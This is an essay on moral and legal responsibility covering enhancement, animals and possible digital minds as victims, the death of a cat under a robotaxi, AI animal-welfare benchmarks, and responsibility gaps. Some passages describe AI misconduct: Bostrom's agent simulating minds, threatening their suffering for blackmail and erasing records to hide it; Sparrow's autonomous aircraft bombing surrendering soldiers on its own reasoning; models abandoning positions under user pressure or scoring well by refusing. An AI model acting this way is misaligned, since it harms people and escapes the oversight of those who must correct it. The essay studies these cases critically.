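If the surgeon does take the drug, she would usually meet the standard of care in English law by operating as well as a competent colleague, even if she could have done better. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English law has required professionals to show the ordinary skill of a competent practitioner in their field, not the highest skill. However, courts expect more of people with greater knowledge. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English judge said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take greater than average precautions. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats exceptional skill and knowledge as circumstances that bear on whether someone took reasonable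 care. A pilot whose enhanced hearing picked up a faint engine fault could not excuse ignoring it on the ground that most pilots would have heard nothing.

Negligence law does not follow Vincent's first premise closely either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although she could not help being inexperienced. The rule protects people whom a bad driver might injure, but it could work against unenhanced professionals. If most surgeons took a safe drug and made fewer mistakes as a result, the standard of ordinary competence would rise, and a surgeon who declined the drug could not use normal human limits as a defence. One question in a University of Oxford research project on enhancement was whether breaching such a higher standard could justify revoking a professional's licence or imposing civil or criminal liability.

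The philosopher Michael Sandel fears that enhancement will cause an "explosion" of responsibility well beyond these professions. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short, and parents might have to answer for a bad temper that a pill could have calmed. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion*, concludes that defenders of cognitive enhancement can answer this worry, though it looks persuasive at first, and that it gives no good reason to resist the technology. One reason to agree is that having an option does not by itself create a duty to take it. Most people could prevent some harm by giving up driving, yet hardly anyone blames them for continuing to drive carefully. A surgeon's duty to take a drug would depend on how much it helped, what it did to her and whether something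 milder would work. These limits are less reassuring for a drug that is very safe and effective, since nobody could then say that taking it was too much to ask.

### The God Machine

Some enhancements might make it harder to hold a person accountable. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever becomes safe and effective, because even a few malicious people could cause a catastrophe with modern weapons. Being forced to undergo enhancement would not necessarily excuse a person's later actions. Persson and Savulescu explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that they want to strengthen people's capacity to feel sympathy when there is a reason for it, such as someone's suffering. A man ordered by a court to take a drug that did this would still weigh reasons for himself, perhaps better than before. He would be in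 a different position from Beth, the philosopher in Alfred Mele's example whose values scientists secretly rewrite.

Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine" is a more difficult case. This imaginary computer monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, and makes the person choose differently or forget the idea. People remain free to commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu do not count the machine as a moral enhancement, because it blocks terrible decisions without improving anyone's motives.

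John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects to this kind of control. He begins with Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes man as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that being good means choosing the good when one could have chosen otherwise, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

Persson and Savulescu answer with an argument from Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman is tempted to kill a rival but decides against it because murder is wrong. A machine would have changed her mind if she had decided to kill, but it never had to. She acted for the same reasons she would have had without the machine, so she deserves the same praise. Similarly, they say, someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked stays there freely.

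Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel a man's passport, he is no longer free to travel, even if he stays at home. If the God Machine replaced a seriously ill patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, she would lose the power to end her life, whether or not she reached for them. Robert Sparrow makes a related point in *Better living through chemistry*, drawing on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under someone else's power. He argues that even an idle God Machine could make people unfree.

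These replies are convincing about freedom but not about responsibility. The man with the cancelled passport still decided to spend the summer at home, and his family can ask him why. A person can live under another's power and remain answerable for what they choose. Harris is right that the machine takes some freedom from the woman who spares her rival, but Persson and Savulescu are right that she deserves credit for her decision.

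The machine makes accountability much harder when it does intervene. A man might decide to kill his brother and, a moment later, have no memory of the decision. He may deserve blame for it because it was his own, but he cannot give his reasons, and no court knows that he made it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson's argument that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims", and the brother would surely agree, because he values his life more than an explanation.

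There is still the problem of who could hold the machine to account. Harris imagines it reasoning that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arranging for future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its work. But they would also have the machine stop members from removing certain acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, from its list of forbidden acts, or adding acts that should always be allowed. The machine could then alter the minds of the people reviewing it. If its designers had wrongly classed an act as always forbidden or always allowed, the assembly could never correct the mistake.

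### Implants and orders

Brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands for a device, raise a more immediate problem because a person and a machine may produce a single movement together. Patients have already used them to move robotic hands. More advanced devices also learn from the user's brain or stimulate it, without waiting for a conscious command. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* considers whether such a device becomes an actor in its own right, but finds that researchers tend to describe both patient and device as machinery. One group, for example, calls patients' decisions a "plastic conditioned pattern of brain activity". That description might help an engineer, but it omits the patient's reasons for a decision, which a victim would want to know.

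Suppose a woman uses an implant to control a robotic arm. She chooses the target, software plans the movement, and the arm strikes a visitor. If she meant to hit him, she must answer for it as she would for a punch. If the software misread her, she is like a driver whose steering has failed, and has an excuse unless she knew the arm was unreliable. Her responsibility is harder to judge if she felt a flash of anger and the arm moved before she had decided whether to act on it. The anger was hers, but people with natural arms usually have a moment to restrain themselves, and the device removed that moment. Recordings of her brain signals might show what the software received, but could not easily show whether she had decided to strike.

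Other implants affect what people want. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, mentions a long-term heroin user whose cravings rose and fell with the stimulation settings. A man who turned up a setting he knew made him violent would be responsible for the results, as a drunk driver is, because he chose to weaken his own control. If his employer controlled the settings, the employer would also owe the victim an explanation.

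Soldiers may have little choice about enhancement, since their commanders can pressure them to accept it. In April 2002 Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, bombed Canadian troops training in Afghanistan, killing four. His lawyers argued that amphetamines, which the US Air Force supplied to keep pilots awake, might have impaired his judgement. In 2004 the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty.

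A drug might make a pilot more alert but less cautious, so it makes little sense to ask whether it raises or lowers his responsibility overall. A treatment that dulled both fear and sympathy would make a soldier better at hitting the right building but worse at seeing that an order was cruel. Obedience is no defence to a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, but this rule depends on soldiers being able to recognise such an order. If a commander had taken that ability away, the commander would bear most of the blame for the shooting. A soldier who volunteered for the treatment, knowing what it would do, would bear more of it himself.

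### Whether superior beings could rightfully harm ordinary people

A much greater enhancement might not only change a person's duties but also create a post-person, whose higher moral status might allow it to harm ordinary people without wronging them. Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that such beings are possible and that nobody should risk creating them.

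Agar starts from three levels of moral status that many philosophers accept. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons, who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable, have more. If three levels exist within the range of known minds, he thinks there are probably others in the unlimited range above us. He compares this with the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because it arose on Earth, and considers his own argument stronger because it rests on three examples instead of one.

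Nobody can say what would qualify a being for the fourth level. Agar replies that we should expect this difficulty if the qualification is a way of thinking we lack, since anyone who really understood it would already have it. He recommends that we defer on this question to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong ones.

Agar fears that post-persons could harm us even while treating us exactly as we deserve. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few persons in an extreme emergency, such as when some nuclear workers must die to save a town. Agar also considers a "supreme opportunity", in which the sacrifice brings a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We do not allow lethal experiments on people for such benefits, but we do allow them on rhesus monkeys. Agar thinks that persons may be protected only because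 they have the highest moral status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose this protection once post-persons existed. They would also get little in return, just as no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient for a Parkinson's treatment developed through experiments on monkeys. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not do so.

Agar's advice to defer to post-persons would also weaken accountability. If a post-person killed someone in an experiment and said that the justification was beyond human understanding, no human court could tell whether this was true. Students of mathematics, by contrast, can check some of their teacher's proofs and learn from experience that the teacher is reliable. Agar would defer only to sincere beings, but a powerful liar would give the same answer as a sincere post-person.

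Allen Buchanan denies that there is a fourth level of moral status. He holds that persons have their status because they can be accountable for reasons, and that everyone with this capacity has equal status, however well or badly they use it. Having the capacity changes how others may treat a being, because they must reason with it instead of manipulating it. Buchanan cannot see how having more of the capacity could make a comparable difference. A being that reasoned far better than we do, or was far kinder, would be more admirable but would have no greater claim to be spared.

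Agar responds that personhood may be only a "weak" threshold. A language school puts students of somewhat different abilities into the same intermediate class, but moves a student who improves enough up to the advanced one. Similarly, the differences between ordinary people might be too small to affect their status, while a much larger difference would. Gray cites a further objection from Stan Husi, who finds it implausible that a being can lose its status by losing some of a capacity but never raise its status by gaining more. But many qualifications work like this. People need to reach the voting age to get a vote, and they don't get a second one for being far above it. Buchanan's position is stronger than Agar's because he can say what changes at his threshold, while Agar asks us to believe in another that he cannot describe.

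Equal status would not protect ordinary people from every disadvantage. Buchanan himself worries that enhanced people might build institutions too complex for others to take part in. He compares the enhanced to bridge players, who may reasonably leave out someone who can play only the children's card game Go Fish.

David DeGrazia tentatively defends a different account, in which all sentient beings have the same moral status but some have more or stronger interests. On this account, we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose, not because the human ranks higher. This account has no superior class, but it may not make ordinary people any safer. Thomas Douglas points out that greatly enhanced beings would probably have more and stronger interests than we do, so others might owe them more anyway. He also warns against choosing a theory because it keeps humans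 at the top, since wanting a theory to be true isn't evidence that it is.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to Agar's claim that post-persons are possible but rejects his conclusion. Humans have probably made life worse for rhesus monkeys, but humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The proper comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only in justified ways, and animals might be no worse off in that world than in one without humans. Even if post-persons did make us worse off, their own lives might be good enough to outweigh the harm. Douglas thinks it is far from clear whether it would have been wrong to bring humans into a world of animals, knowing that the animals would suffer for it. If the post-persons were existing people who had been enhanced,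 they would also benefit by becoming harder to sacrifice. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that enhancement could reduce ordinary people's protection against rightful harm without making the overall distribution of that protection any worse.

Michael Hauskeller questions the idea of a ladder of statuses. He thinks that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as relevant. A rock has no status because it can neither think nor feel, so nothing we do can hurt it. If he is right, Agar cannot simply predict another step from the first three. He has to name a capacity of post-persons and explain why it would justify hurting someone who lacks it. Much depends on which capacity one chooses. Gray bases moral status on vulnerability, and argues that beings who could control their moods and dampen their pain would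 have a lower status than ours. But this view awkwardly suggests that people matter less as they become calmer and more resilient.

Agar's argument depends on lethal experiments on monkeys being permissible, not just common. Someone who thinks they are wrong therefore has no reason to accept that post-persons could rightly experiment on humans. People who defend the experiments because monkeys are less intelligent than humans must explain why post-persons could not justify experiments on humans in the same way. Agar accepts that they could, and holds that the human victims could complain only about the people who created post-persons.

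Buchanan can defend the experiments and still forbid post-persons to use us, because humans can be accountable for reasons and, he thinks, even the cleverest dogs cannot. But human infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot either, so he needs another reason to protect them. DeGrazia's view protects both infants and animals, though he does not claim that a human life and a mouse's life are equally valuable. His view requires people to give an animal's pain the same weight as similar human pain, which would rule out much of what farms and laboratories now do, even where it is legal. Douglas must allow that great benefits to some beings can justify making others worse off, including animals and ourselves. On Hauskeller's approach, a post-person who wanted to experiment on a human would have to take into account the human's ability to suffer and to make plans, which is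 not reduced when a cleverer being arrives. The same approach requires human experimenters to take into account what a monkey can feel.

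## Animals and possible digital minds as victims

To harm a being is to make it worse off, while to wrong it is to break a duty owed to it. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the older one across the street, which harms its owner without wronging her. A nurse who secretly reads a patient's diary wrongs the patient even if nothing bad results. Agents are therefore accountable for harm only if they also broke a duty.

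A duty that concerns one being may be owed to another. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat owes this to the neighbour, who can release them from the promise. Immanuel Kant thought that all duties concerning animals were indirect in this way, owed to people rather than to the animals. On his view, a man who shoots his faithful dog because it is too old to work fails in his duty to humanity, not to the dog, since cruelty to animals hardens people towards one another. Many philosophers now reply that the dog's own interest in not being hurt is reason enough to owe it something.

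We cannot owe anything to a thing that has no point of view. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, explains why with a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Puryear. Switching off an old computer matters *for* the computer, because it stops working, but not *to* it, because it has no experiences.

An agent can be held accountable whether a duty is owed to an animal or is only about the animal. In the second case, an inspector or prosecutor can still demand an explanation on the public's behalf. But whom the duty is owed to usually determines who may complain, who may waive the duty and who receives any compensation.

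### How the law treats different victims

A person injured by a careless driver can sue for medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If the person dies, close relatives can sue, and the state may prosecute the driver. An injured animal cannot sue, and the law mostly treats it as its owner's property.

California has softened the rule that limits damages for an injured pet to its market value. In 2009 Enrique Robledo shot his neighbours' German Shepherd, Gunner, and a vet had to amputate one of the dog's legs. The neighbours sued for $20,789.81 in vet's bills, but the trial court limited them to Gunner's market value, which both sides agreed to treat as $1,000 for the appeal. In *Martinez v. Robledo* (2012), the California Court of Appeal reversed and allowed owners to recover the reasonable and necessary costs of treatment. It followed *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a case about a cat shot with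 a pellet gun, and reasoned that most pets have little or no market value, so the old rule left owners to pay for other people's wrongdoing.

The award still goes to the owner and depends on what the owner spent. An owner who left a wounded dog untreated would have no treatment bills to claim, although the dog would probably suffer more.

Cruelty statutes come closer to protecting animals for their own sake, because they bind owners too. As the Court of Appeal noted, people may generally destroy their own property without committing a crime. An owner's duty not to torture their dog therefore cannot be a duty to themselves as owner, though the statute does not settle whether it is owed to the dog or to the public. These laws usually require a guilty mind. California's main provision covers anyone who "maliciously and intentionally" wounds or kills an animal, which excludes a driver who carelessly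 runs one over. Some other California offences, such as confining an animal without room to exercise, do not mention malice, but they mainly concern people who keep animals.

An artificial system that could suffer would have no legal protection in its own right. Gervais (2023), in *Not Quite Like Us?*, asks whether someone who destroyed a highly intelligent machine could be guilty of murder, which California defines as the unlawful killing of a human being. The cruelty provision covers only living animals. Destroying another person's machine is property damage, and a company may delete its own. An enhanced human has much stronger legal protection. A soldier with an AI-powered arm is plainly still a human being, although Gervais thinks that implants closely connected to the brain could make it harder for courts to distinguish humans from machines. He also cites a survey in which American law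 professors accepted sentience as a reasonable basis for giving AI systems standing, the right to bring a case to court, though legislatures don't have to follow their view.

### The death of KitKat

KitKat, a tabby cat, had lived for six years at Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District, where neighbours called him the Mayor of 16th Street. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, he walked under the front of a driverless taxi waiting for passengers. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. A passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched in front of the car and tried to coax him out. When she moved back, the car pulled away and a rear tyre hit him. He died soon afterwards at a veterinary clinic, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025).

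Three days later Waymo announced that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released security footage that, according to Mission Local (2025), showed the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car moved. Waymo said it had not mentioned Brigman because it did not want to seem to blame her, but this does not explain why its statement also left out the time the cat spent under the car.

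The car could not be held responsible, so a claim would have to be against Waymo. The natural claim was for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, brought by Zeidan as KitKat's owner. Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the accident was "100 percent foreseeable". The cars have no sensors underneath, and she said that they do not keep track of something that has disappeared from view, whereas a person who saw a cat go under a car would know it was still there. Waymo could reply that drivers cannot see under their cars either, and that sensors there would quickly get dirty. A court might also reduce any award because Zeidan let the cat roam beside a busy street.

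Even a successful claim would probably bring a small award. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3903O. Injury to Pet* (2025), covers the reasonable cost of treatment, which was unlikely to be large because the cat died so quickly. California courts do not compensate owners for a pet's lost companionship. They have awarded damages for an owner's distress when someone hurt the pet intentionally, but nobody suggests that Waymo meant to hit KitKat. For the same reason, a prosecution for malicious killing would fail.

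Zeidan could win a large sum only under an 1872 section of the California Civil Code, *Injuries to animals; exemplary damages*. It allows damages beyond compensation for injuring animals wilfully or by gross negligence, "in disregard of humanity". He could argue that Waymo ignored the warning of a 2023 accident, in which a robotaxi from its rival Cruise failed to detect a woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. But gross negligence means much more than ordinary carelessness, and the lack of a sensor that ordinary cars also lack would be weak evidence of it.

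The two accidents had different consequences. Cruise paid the woman a large settlement and lost its licence to operate in California. Waymo expressed sympathy and, as Mission Local reported, promised a donation to a local animal rights organisation. The victim's species does not explain the whole difference, since regulators also accused Cruise of withholding footage. But official paperwork does rank victims by species. After a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, the state's collision report listed the dog under property damage, according to Fortune (2023).

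Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) reported that on 4 November Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's governing board, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether to allow driverless cars. The state regulates these cars, and residents have little say. The year before, a state senator had withdrawn a bill to let cities and counties issue permits. Cummings thought county-by-county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare", though she wanted counties to be able to ask for exceptions in particular areas. She also wanted Waymo to disclose whether the car had detected the impact and alerted a remote operator. This disclosure would have told the public more about the cat's death than Fielder's proposed vote, which would have decided where the cars could go without requiring anyone to explain the death.

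Waymo's defenders had a fair point about proportion. A New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reported that cars kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco each year, and that the city's animal control agency had the bodies of 12 cats in its cooler that week. Hardly anyone asks human drivers for an explanation. KitKat's death became a public matter because people knew him and a company with a press office had killed him.

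### Other harms from AI

A robotaxi accident is only one way in which AI can hurt animals. In a 2023 article, Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker of the University of Melbourne divided these harms into five kinds, which the following examples illustrate:

- **Intentional and illegal or condemned:** a poacher uses software to find protected animals.
- **Intentional but legal and accepted:** an automated system lets a farm keep more chickens in each shed.
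- **Unintentional and direct:** a driverless car runs over a cat.
- **Unintentional and indirect:** a chatbot gives bad advice about keeping rabbits, and an owner follows it.
- **Forgone benefits:** nobody builds a cheap tool that would have detected disease in a herd.

Cruelty law deals mainly with offenders such as poachers. A chicken farm may harm far more animals, but if it complies with welfare rules, it has breached no duty for a court to examine. Failing to provide a benefit is wrong only if someone had a duty to provide it, and few people would say that anyone had a duty to build a helpful tool that was never made.

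Researchers have tried to measure how language models handle animals' interests. The first AnimalHarmBench, presented in 2025, scored how much a model's answers increased the risk of harm to animals. Its developers at the advocacy group Sentient Futures later found serious faults in it. The group's *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* reports that the first edition penalised answers that might encourage illegal animal rescues but treated legal intensive farming as neutral, and that a model could score well by refusing to engage.

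The second edition, since renamed ANIMA, grades a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it acknowledges evidence of sentience and offers less harmful alternatives. Some of its judgements are debatable. One model chose to save a wild boar over a farmed pig because the boar mattered more to its ecosystem, and the grader marked this as prejudice. A reader objected that the answer showed no worrying prejudice, and that species can be a reasonable guide to morally relevant differences, as between an octopus and a shrimp. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored worst. The test's developers credit an instruction about harm to animals in the document Anthropic uses to guide the model's behaviour. They also found that models scored almost perfectly when shown the criteria, which suggests that they can produce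 this reasoning but often do not.

A newer test, MANTA, examines whether a model still shows concern for animals when a user argues against it. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, wrote 1,088 conversations, largely with the help of Claude models. Each starts with an everyday question that bears on an animal's welfare without mentioning it, such as which citrus-spray bark collar to buy. The user then asks directly about welfare and pushes back three times, with objections that may appeal to what most people do, tradition, cost, the futility of one person's choice, or doubts about whether the animal feels pain. Another language model grades the answers from 0 to 1.

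| Model | Noticed the welfare issue unprompted | Kept its position under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Every model's score fell from the first objection to the third. Models defended pets most firmly (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). However, when Luong and colleagues changed only the species in a scenario, the scores differed by just 0.027 on average. Much of the gap may therefore come from the situations in which different animals appeared, such as a kennel or a slaughterhouse.

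The ranking of models is also uncertain. A GPT model graded Claude Opus 4.7, to avoid having one Claude model grade another, and a Claude model graded the other six. Three experts who rated 40 of Claude's conversations agreed only weakly, and their firmness scores averaged 0.27 lower than the automated ones, a difference larger than the gap between Claude and DeepSeek. The test also rewards consistency, so a model that started with a modest commitment to animals and kept to it could score well.

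These tests measure what models write, not how many animals suffer as a result, but a regulator could still ask developers about their scores. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names non-human welfare, which Faunalytics describes as one of the systemic risks that developers should consider. But the only four risks the code requires them to assess in every case are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could consider animals and conclude that its model posed no systemic risk to them.

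### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an artificial agent could harm people who exist only in its simulations. A very capable agent that needs to predict how people will behave might simulate human minds in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through various experiences to observe their reactions, and delete them when it has learned enough. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". He compares the simulated people to laboratory rats that scientists kill at the end of an experiment, and warns that an agent might create and destroy them in enormous numbers. It might also threaten to make them suffer to blackmail someone who cared about them.

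The simulated victims could not complain. The agent would control everything they perceived, and could erase both them and the records of what it had done. Nobody else would have a property claim like Zeidan's for KitKat, because the simulations would run on computers belonging to the agent or its developer. An outsider such as a prosecutor would have to act for them, as in animal cruelty cases.

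The prosecutor would first need to discover the simulations. Logs might show that the agent had used a great deal of computing power, but investigators would have to interpret the computation itself to learn that it had simulated people. They would then have to show that the simulated people could suffer. A transcript of one begging for mercy would prove very little, since language models write such scenes on request. A simulation that reproduced a human brain neuron by neuron would be much better evidence, because its cries would have the same kind of cause as a human being's. Even this would not convince those who, like Christian List, doubt that a conventional computer can be conscious, whatever program it runs.

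McKeown warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a being has no preferences because humans cannot understand them. He discusses Samantha, the conscious operating system in the film *Her*, who has love affairs with hundreds of people at once. Theodore, one of the people she loves, cannot make sense of this, partly because his life is confined to one body. A digital mind that did not resemble a human one might be mistreated without complaining in any way people would recognise.

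### Duties to beings that might not be sentient

One objection is that uncertain sentience cannot support an enforceable duty. Defendants should be able to know in advance what the law forbids, and prosecutors should have to prove that the crime had a victim, which nobody can do for software. If the possibility of sentience were enough, a company might commit an offence whenever it closed a program.

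The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues for precaution when there is credible evidence that animals can suffer. In his view, uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious harm. The United Kingdom applied similar reasoning to crabs, lobsters and octopuses, which Parliament included in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 after a review led by Birch found strong evidence that they were sentient. The Act created a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare, and ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament. It does not impose fines on people who boil lobsters.

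A legislature could also impose heavier duties that do not depend on proving sentience. Drink-driving laws let a prosecutor prove how much alcohol was in a driver's blood instead of proving that the driver was dangerous. Similarly, a law could forbid companies to run detailed simulations of human brains without a licence, and a court would need to decide only whether a company had done so. Companies would know what was forbidden, and closing an ordinary program would remain legal. The duty would protect possible victims and be owed to the public, so it would not matter in court if the simulations turned out to feel nothing.

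This reply works only if lawmakers have some basis for choosing which systems to cover. Researchers can study crabs' nerves and test whether crabs will give up a good shelter to avoid electric shocks. A language model's talk of pain is much weaker evidence. Precaution is therefore easier to justify for a close copy of a brain than for the chatbots that millions of people use, though nobody has yet built such a copy of a human brain.

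## When no human seems responsible for what a machine did

If a machine causes harm that nobody programmed, wanted or expected, its makers and users may all have a good excuse, and today's machines are poor candidates for blame themselves. Philosophers call this lack of an obvious culprit a responsibility gap.

### How learning machines create a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer tells buyers, often in a manual, how its product will behave. If the product behaves that way, the operator can control it and is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

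Machines that learn upset this arrangement because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with different ways of walking. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and while running around a flat it collides with a small child and injures him. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. The argument that nobody is responsible has four steps:

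1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control for some of the things it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias spends most of his paper on the second step. Engineers can read each rule in an old-fashioned expert system and correct any that are wrong. But a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, so engineers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it also keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, however well its programmers do their work. For example, a system that learns where to send the elevators in an office tower will occasionally leave someone waiting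 for half an hour, even if its makers can prove that it will eventually minimize the average wait.

Matthias accepts that some accidents have no culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that machines that learn will make such cases much more common. Society could avoid this by giving up such machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

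### The weapon and the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and it has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for fighters. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

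The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

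Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells may land off target and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it.

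The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if others can punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer in the right way. If one did, it would count as a person, and sending it to war would no longer keep soldiers out of danger.

Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because they would have to either hold nobody responsible, which wrongs the victims, or punish an officer for a decision the officer did not make. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while,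 but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

Sparrow's argument depends on the possibility of a machine that is independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not independent enough to bear it. He defends this possibility by citing child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. However, most people would blame a commander more for sending armed ten-year-olds into a village than for sending armed adults. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of conscripting children and using them in combat, an offence that does not depend on what any particular child did. If a commander gives a gun to an adult who then murders someone, the adult can take much of the blame, but a child or a machine cannot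 take it in the same way.

### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, a self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
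- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their actions to one another. A doctor relies on an AI diagnosis but cannot tell the patient the reasons for it.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. A welfare office refuses a claim on the advice of software whose private supplier won't disclose how it works.
- **Active responsibility:** people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern.

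One of these gaps can occur without the others. A hospital might be able to explain exactly why it chose a diagnostic system and how the system was tested, even if nobody was to blame for a wrong diagnosis. The welfare office might clearly be to blame for signing a contract that let its supplier keep secrets, even though none of its officials could explain the refused claim. This could happen even if the software were simple and unable to learn. The culpability gap is not new. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no individual seems responsible for the result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

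Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that as robots take over more work and cause more harm, people will want someone punished when nobody deserves it. Psychological experiments suggest that people who learn of a wrong look for a culprit and want the punishment to match the culprit's blame, not just to deter others. But a person deserves punishment only for intending a harm, or for being reckless or grossly negligent about it. Robots probably lack the mental capacities this requires, and their makers will often have done none of these things. Insurance can pay the victims, but people would still want someone punished.

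Someone who believes in deserved punishment might say this is no injustice, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher agrees but worries that people may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

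*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the wish to punish with a debunking argument, which uses the origin of an intuition as a reason to distrust it. Even if this argument succeeded, Danaher's practical worry would remain, because people can act on an intuition they have no good reason to trust.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

One reply to the gap argument rejects its first premise. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot control whether it bites or predict which child it will bite, but could have kept it on a lead. Similarly, people who release an unpredictable machine may be responsible for what it does because they controlled the decision to release it.

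Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation. In one example, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter would attribute this injury to the people who used the robot in the home and to those who designed and approved it. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk to residents.

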